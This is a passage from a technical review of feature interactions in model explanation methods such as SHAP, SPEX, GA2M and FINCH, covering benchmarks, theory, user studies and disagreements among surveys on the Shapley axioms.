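A compromise is to plant interactions in real data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) does this for audits that test whether a language model answers differently for people with different combinations of attributes, such as gender identity and sexual orientation. It uses the answers of three language models to build datasets that keep the main effects but have no interactions, then shifts the answers for a few chosen combinations by a known amount. One version rounds the answers to a survey scale, and another copies an interaction pattern from the real answers. Because the affected combinations are known, the benchmark can count both missed interactions and false alarms in data that keep much of their natural structure. However, the researchers still choose where to plant most of the shifts and how large to make them, and an interaction that a language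 model learned by itself may be weaker or spread over more combinations.

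## How much trained models rely on interactions

Researchers can measure what they lose by leaving interactions out. They can train a model that cannot represent interactions and compare its accuracy with that of an unrestricted model, or approximate a trained model with a simpler formula and measure the error. Depending on the method, estimates of the loss range from almost nothing to more than half of a model's behaviour.

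### Additive and unrestricted models on tabular data

Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, trained four kinds of unrestricted model (random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines) on 13 public datasets, along with an additive model that has one smooth curve per feature. They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones and so applies only to the eight datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The unrestricted models averaged 0.917, the additive model 0.900 and a linear model 0.883. Replacing straight lines with curves therefore raised the average by 0.017, as much as dropping the additive restriction did.

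The gap of 0.017 is small in absolute terms, but it means that the additive model ranks 10% of pairs wrongly instead of 8.3%, about a fifth more errors. Selbæk and Hammer write both that predictors without interactions "come close to the black box itself" and, a few paragraphs later, that none of them "approaches the black box".

They attribute the gap to interactions, though some of it could come from tuning or from sudden jumps that smooth curves cannot follow. They did not test a pairwise model such as a GA2M, which adds terms for chosen pairs, so the study does not show how much of the gap one would close. In Enouen and Liu's bicycle-rental model, one pair term and one curve explained 84% of the variance, which suggests a few pairs can sometimes be enough.

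### Rebuilding predictions from explanations

Selbæk and Hammer mainly aim to test explanation methods, on the premise that a good explanation of a model's behaviour should contain enough information to reproduce the model's outputs. They read each feature's effect from a curve, add up the effects for a new case and compare the total with the model's output. Partial dependence and ALE supply the curves directly. SHAP and LIME give scores for individual cases, so the researchers build each curve by sorting the cases into up to 20 bins by the feature's value and averaging the scores in each bin.

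| Source of the curves | R² against the model's output | AUC against the real outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.71 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.54 | 0.845 |

The SHAP curves rank outcomes almost as well as the additive model, but they miss a fifth of the variance in the outputs of the models they explain. Some of the missed variance may come from the choice of scale, because the study explains classifiers in probabilities, and a model that is additive in log-odds has interactions in probabilities.

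A method gets no credit under this construction for showing interactions, because the rebuilt predictor is a sum of single-feature curves and has no term for a pair. Suppose the model is x₁x₂, and both features are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. The SHAP value of each feature is x₁x₂/2, so the two values add up to the exact prediction in every case. But when x₁ = 1, its SHAP value is ½ in half the cases and −½ in the other half, which averages to zero. The same is true for the other feature values, so the rebuilt predictor outputs zero everywhere.

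Selbæk and Hammer chose this restriction deliberately. A flexible model trained on the explanations could learn interactions that the explanations never contained, and the test would then measure that model instead of the explanations. Interpolating between the SHAP totals of nearby cases would not work either, because those totals equal the model's predictions minus a constant, however SHAP divides them among the features. Adding a surface for every pair of features is possible in principle, but the spam dataset has 57 features, which form 1,596 pairs. Most of the surfaces would be close to flat, and choosing which to keep would require the fitting that the test is meant to avoid.

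SHAP's lead in the table is therefore not evidence that it conveys interactions better. On simulated data with independent features, it did 0.005 worse than partial dependence. Selbæk and Hammer prove that when features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is the best additive approximation, so its error is exactly the share of variance due to interactions. On the real datasets the features were dependent, and 48% of the results for the other three methods exceeded the partial dependence score, which would have been the ceiling had the features been independent. So the 0.30 that partial dependence misses is not an estimate of how much the models rely on interactions. Giving each curve a fitted weight raised the R² of their sum from 0.70 to 0.81 without adding any interactions.

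### Interactions in hyperparameter tuning

Another way to measure the loss is to add interactions one order at a time. *HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) does this for hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The hyperparameters take the place of features, and v(S) is the best performance available from tuning only those in S, with the others left at their defaults.

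In their experiments, scores for sets of up to three hyperparameters reproduced v(S) almost perfectly, with an R² close to 1. Larger interactions existed but contributed little. This is less surprising for small problems. With four hyperparameters, for example, only one of the 15 non-empty sets has more than three members. The R² also gives extra weight to very small and very large sets.

Leaving out the low-order interactions did make tuning worse. Wever and colleagues built an optimizer that tuned each hyperparameter separately. It tuned the individual settings well, but their analysis showed that it missed improvements that required changing settings together. In a second test, they used different importance scores to pick two hyperparameters and tuned only those. Picking by Shapley values, which include a share of every interaction, led to better results than picking by main effects alone.

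For one transformer, a type of language model, tuning either the learning rate or the optimizer's momentum gave a similar improvement, so the two settings were equally important and had a negative interaction. An importance score for a single tuned configuration would mostly credit whichever setting the tuning procedure happened to change.

### Searching long texts for a few strong interactions

Computing every interaction is impossible for long texts. A passage of 100 words has about 75 million sets of five words, and most methods for calculating interaction indices become impractical at around 20 features. In *SPEX*, Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) assume that only a few sets matter. In one of their examples, "Her acting never fails to impress", single-feature methods give "never" and "fails" positive scores, which hides that the praise depends on the two words together.

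SPEX masks many different combinations of words, records the model's output for each, and uses a Fourier transform to write the output as a sum with one coefficient for every set of words. A coefficient is added if an even number of the words in its set are masked and subtracted if the number is odd. A pure interaction effect is added only when the whole set is present. Kang and colleagues prefer Fourier coefficients because they are less sensitive to noise. Calculating the pure effect of ten words involves adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, so small errors accumulate, whereas a Fourier coefficient is an average.

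The search works as follows:

1. Choose masking patterns that sort the coefficients into groups, so that the measurements give the total of each group. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain only one large coefficient.
2. Repeat the measurements with the masking of certain words switched. Switching one word reverses the sign of every coefficient whose set includes it, while switching two words of the same set leaves the sign unchanged. The pattern of signs therefore identifies the set.
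3. Choose the switches with an error-correcting code, the kind of code that recovers a message from a noisy line. For sets of up to five words in a text of 1,000, about 50 switching patterns are enough.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the other groups. This can leave another group with only one large coefficient, so the search continues.

Kang and colleagues tested how well the resulting formula predicts a model's output for 10,000 random maskings of each text. They used a small classifier for film reviews and a three-billion-parameter Llama model for two sets of reading questions. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% more faithful than single-feature methods, including SHAP and LIME. The search can fail if a model's output depends on many interactions of similar size, because each group then no longer contains just one large coefficient.

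*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP's R² in these tests was below zero, which means it predicted worse than always guessing the average. But SHAP was not designed to predict outputs with about half the words masked. In the earlier example, the model outputs 1 only when three words are all present. SHAP gives each word ⅓, so it predicts ⅔ when two are present, though the model outputs 0. Over all eight combinations, SHAP's R² is −0.90, while the best linear fit reaches 0.43. Both methods give each word a single number, so the difference in R² is not due to one of them showing interactions.

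A linear fit is therefore a fairer comparison, and Butler and colleagues use one called LASSO, which sets unneeded coefficients to zero. SPEX needs roughly 20,000 model runs for 100 inputs, which is a lot of computation for a large model. Their method, ProxySPEX, needs about a tenth as many. It masks words at random, trains boosted decision trees to predict the model's outputs from which words were masked, and calculates the Fourier coefficients directly from the trees. Keeping about 200 coefficients gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping them all.

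ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than LASSO, a linear fit, on four datasets of texts and captioned images. Two of the datasets used texts of 256 to 512 words. If these percentages are ratios, LASSO reached 80% to 87% of ProxySPEX's score. As the number of runs grew, LASSO stopped improving while ProxySPEX continued to improve, which suggests that ProxySPEX was learning real interactions. With the same number of runs, SPEX was often no better than LASSO.

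ProxySPEX needs fewer model runs because it assumes that strong interactions come with strong interactions among fewer of the same features. Butler and colleagues checked this on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. More than 80% of the sets made by removing one feature from one of the strongest sets were also among the strongest. Decision trees suit this pattern because they add one feature at a time. But the pattern partly follows from the Fourier transform. The three-word model has only one pure effect, yet it has eight Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of the three words. The 80% figure therefore does not show that the smaller sets have effects of their own.

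Because of the same assumption, the method misses some interactions. If a model's output depends only on whether the number of masked words among three is odd or even, no single word or pair is informative, so the trees have no useful first split. REPID also failed on this interaction, but SPEX could identify it directly as a single coefficient.

In one of the reading tasks, people had marked the sentences needed to answer each question, and the interactions SPEX found overlapped with those sentences. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) argues that the marks cannot confirm how the sentences combine, because they form a flat list, and that the method has been tried on only a handful of datasets. All the R² tests also use texts with half their words missing, which are unusual, and a model may use interactions differently when it reads the complete text.

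### The claim that networks use few interactions

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, offer a theoretical reason to expect that few interactions matter. They work with pure interaction effects and prove a limit on the number of strong ones in a trained network, under three conditions:

- No set of more than M inputs has a pure effect.
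- On average, the network becomes more confident as it sees more of the input.
- Confidence does not fall too quickly when inputs are masked. With m′ of m inputs left, the average gain in output over a fully masked input must be at least (m′/m)ᵖ times as large as with all m, for some fixed p.

They tested three language models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences. In each sentence they selected ten words, which form 1,024 sets, and called a set strong if its effect was at least 5% of the largest effect. On average only about 30 to 50 sets were strong, while the theoretical limit was between 184 and 293. The second condition held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model. The theorem does not cover the remaining sentences, but they also had few strong interactions, about 43 to 80. The average value of p was between 1.1 and 1.2.

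The first condition already assumes much of what makes the result attractive, because limiting the size of the sets also limits their number. With ten words and M = 3, this condition alone leaves only 175 of the 1,023 nonempty sets. In their experiments, however, Ren and colleagues set M to 9, which for ten words excludes only the set of all ten.

The limit is so weak that the three conditions do not guarantee a short list. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of nine words is present, and a tenth word has no effect. This model meets all three conditions with M = 9 and p = 1, but every nonempty set of the nine words has a pure effect of +1 or −1, which gives 511 equally strong interactions. The theorem still holds because its limit includes a correction that can be large when effects of different orders cancel.

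Ren and colleagues acknowledge that "or" relations of this kind produce many interactions, as when a network recognises sky from any one of many blue patches. They suggest treating the whole relation as a single concept. The number of interactions in a network therefore depends partly on which relations may be counted as a single concept. Their other exceptions include periodic functions and tasks such as deciding whether a sequence has an odd number of ones.

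Noise is a more practical problem. If each output has a small independent error, the error in the pure effect of ten words is typically 32 times as large, so almost every large set appears to have an effect. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier search based on pure effects failed in practice for this reason, so they switched to the Fourier transform. The 5% threshold can also hide small effects that add up, although Ren and colleagues found that the strength of the weaker interactions fell roughly exponentially.

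### The interaction bottleneck

*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) studies which interactions networks learn most easily. It measures how strongly two inputs interact when a given number of other inputs is present. The paper calls that number the "order" of the interaction, but "context size" is a clearer name because it counts the surrounding inputs, not the members of the interacting set. In the model x₁x₂, for example, the two inputs interact equally strongly at every context size, even though no larger set of inputs interacts.

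The researchers found a U-shaped pattern in networks for images, three-dimensional shapes, text and tables. Average interactions between two inputs were strong when less than about a tenth or more than about nine-tenths of the other inputs were present, and much weaker in between. The researchers attribute the weaker middle to the variety of medium-sized contexts, where a context is the set of other inputs present. With 20 inputs, a pair has one empty context and one full context, but 48,620 contexts of nine inputs. During training, these contexts push the weights in different directions, and the pushes largely cancel. The proof assumes that the pushes average zero. To match the measured curves, the researchers also had to use a much smaller number of inputs than the real one.

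The measurement can produce the same U shape even if the model has no difficulty learning. It averages a pair's interaction over all contexts of one size before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative effects cancel. If the interaction varied at random between contexts, its average over 48,620 contexts would typically be about 220 times smaller than its size in a single context. A weak average at the middle sizes can therefore result from many strong interactions that cancel.

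Two features can also interact strongly in a large context when no large set of features interacts. In x₁x₂ − x₁x₂x₃ − x₁x₂x₄, the interaction of x₁ and x₂ is 1 with neither of the other features present, 0 with one and −1 with both. Its size follows the U shape, yet no interaction involves more than three features. The bottleneck is thus compatible with Ren and colleagues' finding that large sets rarely have pure effects. The distinction between context size and set size may also explain an apparent conflict with a talk by Deng, in *Unified Explanation of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, who said that the difficulty of interactions rises exponentially with their complexity. The two would fit if Deng meant the number of inputs in the set by complexity.

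Deng and colleagues then trained networks with a penalty on interactions in either small or large contexts. On one set of photographs, the gap between test and training error was 0.38 for a network discouraged from using large contexts, 0.58 for an ordinary network and 0.76 for one discouraged from using small contexts. On census data, the same three kinds of network had accuracies of 42%, 38% and 7% on deliberately altered inputs. In the experiments on tabular data, however, all the kinds of network had similar accuracy on ordinary test cases, so similar accuracy doesn't show that two networks use similar interactions.

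### Why the estimates differ

Different measures can also give very different answers for a single model. Suppose the output is 3x₁ + x₁x₂, where the features are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The best additive approximation is 3x₁. The output is 4, 2, −2 or −4, and its sign always matches that of x₁.

| What is measured | Part due to the interaction |
|---|---|
| Errors in predicting the sign of the output | None |
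| Variance of the output | 10% |
| Combined size of the terms in one prediction | 25% |
| Oh's interaction share | 40% |

Dropping the interaction doesn't affect a classifier that uses only the sign. Variance squares the terms, which gives large ones extra weight, so the interaction looks smaller than it does in any single prediction. The last row uses the measure from Oh, which compares the average size of features' standalone effects with that of their interactions. Its value is higher still because the interaction counts once for each feature, while x₂ has no standalone effect.

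On six real datasets with six kinds of model each, Oh's measure attributes 42% to 79% of the explained effect to interactions. These percentages are not comparable with the AUC gap of 0.017. They probably overstate the role of interactions, because the measure lets opposite standalone effects cancel before taking their size but doesn't do the same for interactions. Oh also notes that the steps in tree-based models can look like interactions in individual comparisons. Each combination of dataset and model contributed only ten predictions.

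By Oh's criterion, how often interactions were active varied widely between datasets but little between models trained on the same data. Interactions were active for 78% to 90% of the features and predictions in Californian house prices, where latitude and longitude act together, compared with 7% to 17% for census incomes and for house prices in Ames, Iowa, two datasets with many yes-or-no columns.

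The interaction share varied more. On a bank's marketing data, it ranged from 52% for a neural network to 79% for TabNet, another kind of neural network, although both were right in 88.4% of test cases. To explain one client's prediction, a bank therefore has to look for interactions in the model it uses, with that client's data as the input.

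## What people can understand of an interaction

A bank that finds an interaction behind a prediction about a client still has to explain it to a loan officer or the client. Researchers have designed many ways to draw interactions but have rarely tested whether people understand them. Most studies with participants use plots that treat each feature separately, so they provide only indirect evidence of how well people understand interactions.

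### Ways to draw an interaction

An interaction between two features is usually shown as a heat map. The map shows how the interaction varies over the whole range of both, but the reader has to compare colours across an area instead of following a line. A third feature requires several maps, as in Enouen and Liu's model of Californian house prices.

Other charts show interaction scores for a single prediction. The shapiq package by Muschalik and colleagues draws a network in which points stand for features and lines for pairs of features. It also adapts two charts from the SHAP software. A force plot lays positive and negative scores end to end, and a bar plot can rank interactions by their importance over many predictions. These charts show an interaction's size but not how it changes with the features' values. They also get crowded quickly, since a network of ten features can have 45 lines.

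For text, Archipelago colours groups of words by their effect on the prediction and draws arrows between words that interact, even if they are far apart. For images, it outlines groups of regions. When Tsang and colleagues applied it to chest X-rays that a network had classified as showing COVID-19, the outlines tended to fall on the large blood vessels near the heart.

Regional methods such as REPID keep the familiar line plot but draw a separate curve for each part of the dataset. Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, instead build up an interaction step by step for a single case:

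1. Choose a feature for the horizontal axis, such as the hour of the day in a model of bicycle rentals. Plot the model's average prediction at each value.
2. Add a second feature. Keep only the rows that resemble the present case on that feature, such as other weekend days, and draw a new curve from them.
3. Continue adding features, which narrows the selection further. Show the overall curve, the previous curve and the new one, and colour the area between the last two.

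In the rental model, the overall curve peaks at the rush hours, while the weekend curve peaks in the afternoon. Restricting the rows to winter weekends lowers the curve again. FINCH never shows more than three curves, however many features the user adds. Each selection contains at least the 50 rows most similar to the case being explained, so if the case is unusual, some of them may not be very similar to it.

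FINCH uses only real rows, which avoids impossible inputs such as a winter day in July. But its averages roughly follow the conditional rule, so correlation can look like an interaction. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, the features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.5, and the case being explained has x₂ = 1. At x₁ = 1, the first curve is at 1.5, because x₂ averages 0.5 there. FINCH has an optional view that adds the main effect of the new feature, here also 1.5, and treats any remaining difference as interaction. The sum is 3 but the model's output is 2, so this view would show an interaction of −1 even though the model has no interaction.

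### Studies of plots without interactions

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, measured the mental effort of reading additive models. They compared three explanations of Boston house prices: a linear model drawn as a bar chart, a GAM drawn as a grid of curves, and a hybrid called COGAM, which keeps some curves and turns the other features into bars. Their measure of complexity counts the sections into which turning points divide a curve, so three turning points give four sections.

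In the main experiment, 398 people each studied one explanation and then tried to reproduce parts of it from memory. They also answered questions, with the explanation in view again, about how much the price would change if one factor changed between two given values. The GAM took the longest to read, and people remembered it least accurately. But its readers gave the most accurate answers about changes, followed by readers of the hybrid and then of the linear model. The hybrid was as quick to read and as easy to remember as the bar chart.

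These participants were unusually good at reading charts. Of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey, only about one in five passed the screening test.

All three models were additive, so changing a factor from one given value to another had the same effect whatever the house's other features. With an interaction, the effect would depend on those features too, so the reader would have to look them up first. Abdul and colleagues leave heat maps to future work, noting that a measure of effort for them would have to account for how people perceive areas and small differences in colour.

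Professionals also misread simple plots. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists using either a GAM or SHAP to examine a model of incomes. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age. Only four participants noticed that something was wrong, and on average they found 2.5 of the six problems. They still rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant accepted the jump at 38, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

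Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the scores meant in a chart for one prediction, and 1.9% could do so for plots of a feature's effect. About half did not understand the plots at all. In half the survey conditions, the researchers swapped the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. The swap lowered people's confidence in the model but not their willingness to deploy it.

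GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users and reported less mental effort. The two groups saw different models as well as different plots, so this result alone does not favour models without interactions. The GAM had one curve per feature, while SHAP explained boosted trees, whose interactions appear in a plot of SHAP values only as unexplained scatter. The study did not test any plot designed to show an interaction. A pair's score is harder to define than a single feature's, so people who cannot say what a single feature's score means will probably struggle with a pair's score too.

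### Studies of plots with interactions

*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) proposed adding pairs of features to GAMs and cited earlier evidence that users could interpret GAMs without pairs. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) tested doctors on models with plots for both single features and pairs. The results suggest that doctors can interpret these plots correctly and feel confident doing so. However, the study also found several problems, and the doctors' understanding depended on how complex the plots were.

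Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts, one of whom had helped define the tool's requirements. After a guided introduction, the experts used it on their own with diabetes data. They all quickly understood how rows were selected for one feature, though some needed help once they added more features. The view that separates main effects from interactions was the hardest. All five struggled with it, and only three eventually felt they understood it.

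The experts gave FINCH 82 out of 100 on a standard usability scale and agreed that it helped them understand the model. But the published results are ratings and observations rather than counts of correct answers, and the study had no comparison group. It therefore shows that experts liked the tool, but doesn't establish whether they understood the model better than they would have with SHAP alone.

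People without technical training may assume that effects add up even when nothing in the explanation indicates that they do. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored applications for a higher credit limit. The participants saw SHAP scores, ICE curves and a counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest set of changes that would produce a different result. When asked how an applicant could raise his score from 31 to 50, all nine assumed they could add up the effects from several ICE curves.

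Xuan and colleagues count adding the ICE curves as a correct use of them, but it works only if the features do not interact. If a model's output is x₁x₂ and both features are 0, each feature's curve is flat because the other feature is 0. Adding the curves therefore predicts no change when both features increase to 1, but the output rises from 0 to 1.

All nine participants also assumed that one applicant's curves would apply to other applicants, which Xuan and colleagues do count as a mistake. The two assumptions are closely related because, in a model whose features do not interact, everyone's curves have the same shape and their effects can be added.

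The counterfactual explanation was easier to use correctly. Everyone understood that the applicant had to make all the suggested changes together. People can evidently follow a joint requirement when an explanation presents it as a single instruction. They may not have recognised an interaction, though, because reaching a target can also take two changes in an additive model.

Extra plots did not reliably correct misunderstandings. When the participants saw all three explanations side by side, they tended to rely on a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already believed. Xuan and colleagues therefore built a chatbot that first tells people why an explanation cannot answer their question and then offers one that can. In an online study of 316 people, the chatbot made participants better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The study used SHAP scores and ICE curves, not interaction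 plots, but it suggests that an interaction chart beside a SHAP chart should come with a note about what the SHAP scores leave out.

### Agreement with human labels

Tsang and colleagues evaluated Archipelago by comparing its scores with existing human labels for phrases and images, not by asking people to use it. Its scores correlated highly with the phrase labels partly because both measure total sentiment. For images, the team checked whether high-scoring regions belonged to an object of the class the network had predicted. They again used each method's most extreme scores and measured agreement by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. Archipelago's AUC was 0.92, compared with 0.79 for Integrated Gradients, 0.63 for Shapley-Taylor and 0.53 for the Shapley interaction index.

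Agreement of this kind measures plausibility, which is how well an explanation matches what people expect, rather than faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model does. Suppose a network recognises boats mainly by the water around them. A faithful explanation would give the water a high score, and the image test would count this as an error. A program that outlined the boat would get a perfect result without running the network.

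Plausible scores may also be faithful if the model uses the same evidence as people, but the labels cannot show that it does. For example, a doctor who thought the blood vessels outlined on an X-ray were an implausible sign of COVID-19 could not tell whether the explanation was wrong or had exposed a flaw in the classifier. To test faithfulness, a researcher has to examine the model itself, for instance by removing features and checking whether the scores predict the new outputs, as Muschalik and colleagues did when they compared indices.

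A second test by Tsang and colleagues compared scores for individual words with the coefficients of a separate linear model trained on the same reviews. Archipelago's scores had the highest correlation, 0.81. The test doesn't measure agreement with people or faithfulness to BERT, the model the scores were meant to explain.

Even a faithful interaction score can lead to a wrong conclusion. In a model trained on ad-click data, Archipelago found an interaction between the user's device and the banner's position. Tsang and colleagues took this to mean that the model "decides the banner position" from the device. The interaction shows only that the effect of the position on the model's output depends on the device, not that the model determines where the banner goes.

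### Too much information or too little

Muschalik and colleagues warn that plots of higher-order interactions could overload people with information and lead them to misinterpret a model. Research on other kinds of explanations supports their concern. The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 people in which longer explanations with more concepts slowed readers down and left them less satisfied. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, cited by Kaur and colleagues, found that seeing too much of a model's workings can make people more likely to follow its mistakes.

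But a simple explanation can mislead people too. In the COGAM experiment, the bar chart was quick to read, but people who used it gave the least accurate answers about changes. Where features interact, a simple chart may not contain the answer. For example, the three earlier functions all have Shapley values of ½ and ½ but behave differently when one feature is missing.

Adding a score for the pair solves this problem. With Shapley-Taylor scores of order two, the three functions have these explanations:

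| Function | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of the pair | Output without x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/2 | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

To find the output without x₂, the reader drops every score that involves x₂, which leaves the score of x₁. One extra score is unlikely to overload anyone, but 45 might. The warning about overload is therefore a better reason to limit the number of interactions in a chart than to leave them all out.

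Interactive controls could help with this. Participants in *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for image models, found that filters helped them focus on relevant information without feeling overwhelmed. A filter for interactions would still need to show how much the hidden interactions contribute to the prediction, because many small ones can add up to a large effect.

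A limited search of research from 2025 and 2026 found no controlled study that gave people the same explanation with and without interactions and compared how well they understood the model. Kleinau and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which domain experts preferred to see interactions, such as the one between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. That preference is a reason to offer experts interaction plots, but people can misread a plot they prefer, as the confident data scientists in Kaur's study did.

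## Where the surveys agree and disagree

Five surveys published since 2021 discuss feature interactions, some at length and some in passing. They disagree even on whether SHAP satisfies the axioms that define the Shapley value. Some of their disagreements are real, while others arise because the surveys cover different methods or use the same word in different senses.

### Subjects, sources and authors

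The five surveys come from only three groups of authors. Tsang and colleagues published a short survey of interactions in 2021, and two of them, Enouen and Liu, followed it in 2026 with a much longer one. The longer survey is still a draft. Several of its references to later sections appear as question marks, and its formula for the Shapley-Taylor index multiplies by a number where it should divide. For the product x₁x₂x₃x₄, the printed formula gives each pair a score of 6 instead of ⅙.

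Deng and colleagues (2025) survey the theory of attribution for deep networks. The research group of Quanshi Zhang, a coauthor of that survey, also produced a 2024 review of game-theoretic interactions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) classifies the methods that give each feature one score and proposes a checklist for researchers who report such scores. The table leaves out the 2024 review, which has the narrowest subject.

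| Survey | Subject | Choice of works | View of interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsang and colleagues | Finding and explaining interactions, from farm trials to neural networks | No stated search method | A full explanation must include them |
| Enouen and Liu | Interactions and additive models | Works related to interactions, centred on GAMs and SHAP | They link SHAP to additive models |
| Deng and colleagues | Theory of attribution for deep networks | No stated search method | Newer methods should score them directly |
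| Sarpong and Commey | Single-feature scores for one prediction | 105 works, with published search terms | They extend single-feature scores |

Interactions get little space in the survey by Sarpong and Commey, partly because of its search terms. None of the four queries they ran on each database contains the word "interaction". They do discuss Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians, but a search for axioms, faithfulness and adversarial attacks would miss much of the research on interactions. The search also covered only publications up to the end of 2024, though they later added one paper from 2025.

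Some survey authors evaluate their own work. Tsang and Liu helped develop Archipelago, which gets the best marks in their 2021 survey. Deng and colleagues judge many methods by three requirements that Deng had proposed in the 2023 paper on fourteen attribution methods. A good mark in these surveys is therefore not independent confirmation of the earlier papers, though the judgements may still be right.

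Enouen and Liu, Deng and colleagues, and Sarpong and Commey all list the same three rules for handling absent features: a fixed baseline, the marginal average and the conditional average. All three surveys treat the choice of rule as a major difference between methods. Deng and colleagues and Sarpong and Commey both point out that nobody has a set of correct attributions for real networks to test methods against. Tsang and colleagues call for better user studies, and Sarpong and Commey find that tests with experts in real applications are still rare.

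### Does SHAP ignore interactions?

Tsang and colleagues list LIME, SHAP, permutation importance, Integrated Gradients and TCAV among the most popular methods, and write that they "only look at the effects had by each of the features individually". This fairly describes the output of the first four, which is one score per feature. It fits TCAV less well. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with sample images, and a concept can involve many pixels at once.

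The sentence describes SHAP incorrectly. Enouen and Liu, two of its three authors, give the correct formula in their later draft, in which SHAP divides the pure effect of each set of features equally among the features in that set. Integrated Gradients and permutation importance also include interactions. Sarpong and Commey point out that the scores from LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are all coefficients of a linear model with no interaction terms, but such coefficients can still include the effects of interactions.

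The later surveys still use both descriptions. Deng and colleagues give the formula for the equal division, but also write that classic Shapley methods "often overlook higher-order interactions among features". Enouen and Liu call LIME and SHAP "ill-equipped for handling or describing" interactions such as negation. SHAP does handle the interaction in "not good", by giving half of it to each word, but it cannot describe it. Sarpong and Commey are more precise. For the model x₁x₂, they label the scores of ½ and ½ "interaction split evenly".

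The surveys therefore agree on the mathematics and differ only in wording, but the wording can lead to a mistake. Someone who believes that SHAP ignores interactions may mistake its scores for main effects and add interaction scores to them. For 2x₁ + 3x₂ + 4x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, SHAP gives x₁ a score of 4 and x₂ a score of 5. Adding the pair's pure effect of 4 would bring the total to 13, although the output is 9, because the SHAP scores already include that effect.

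### The 2021 axiom table

Tsang and colleagues compare nine methods by six axioms:

- **Completeness:** the scores sum to the output minus the baseline output.
- **Set Attribution:** if the model is a sum of functions of separate groups of features, each group's score is the change in its own function.
- **Sensitivity:** a feature scores zero if the model never uses it, and scores something other than zero if it alone differs from the baseline and the output changes.
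- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- **Linearity:** the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of the scores for each.
- **Symmetry:** two features that the model treats alike get the same score if they have the same value and the same baseline.

Their verdicts on six of the methods are as follows.

| Method | Completeness | Set Attribution | Sensitivity | Implementation invariance | Linearity | Symmetry |
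|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| SHAP | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shapley-Taylor | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Hessians | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Archipelago | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The verdicts on SHAP are surprising because linearity and symmetry are two of the four axioms that together only the Shapley value satisfies, as Deng and colleagues note. In Sarpong and Commey's table of axioms, exact Shapley values satisfy linearity, symmetry and both parts of sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey don't address the conflict because the 2021 survey is not among the ten earlier surveys they compare with theirs. The 2021 survey also contradicts itself. In the text, Tsang and colleagues write that Shapley-Taylor keeps all the Shapley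 axioms if every feature is binary.

A likely cause is that the axioms have two versions. Shapley's symmetry axiom applies to a game and requires that two players get the same score if they add the same amount to every coalition. The axiom in the 2021 table comes from the paper on Integrated Gradients and applies to a model. Sarpong and Commey define the two versions separately. The value function turns a model into a game, and two features that are interchangeable in the model may not be interchangeable in the game.

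Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂ and a third feature, x₃, is an exact copy of x₁ that the model never uses. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. When all three features are 1, the Shapley values are

| Rule for absent features | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline of 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Marginal average | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Conditional average | ¼ | ½ | ¼ |

Under the conditional rule, knowing x₃ is as good as knowing x₁, so the two share the credit and each gets ¼. This violates sensitivity, because the model doesn't use x₃. x₁ and x₂ also get different scores, even though the model treats them alike and they have the same value and the same average. Shapley's own axioms still hold, because in the game x₁ is interchangeable with x₃ but not with x₂. Once x₃ is present, x₁ adds nothing, while x₂ still adds ½.

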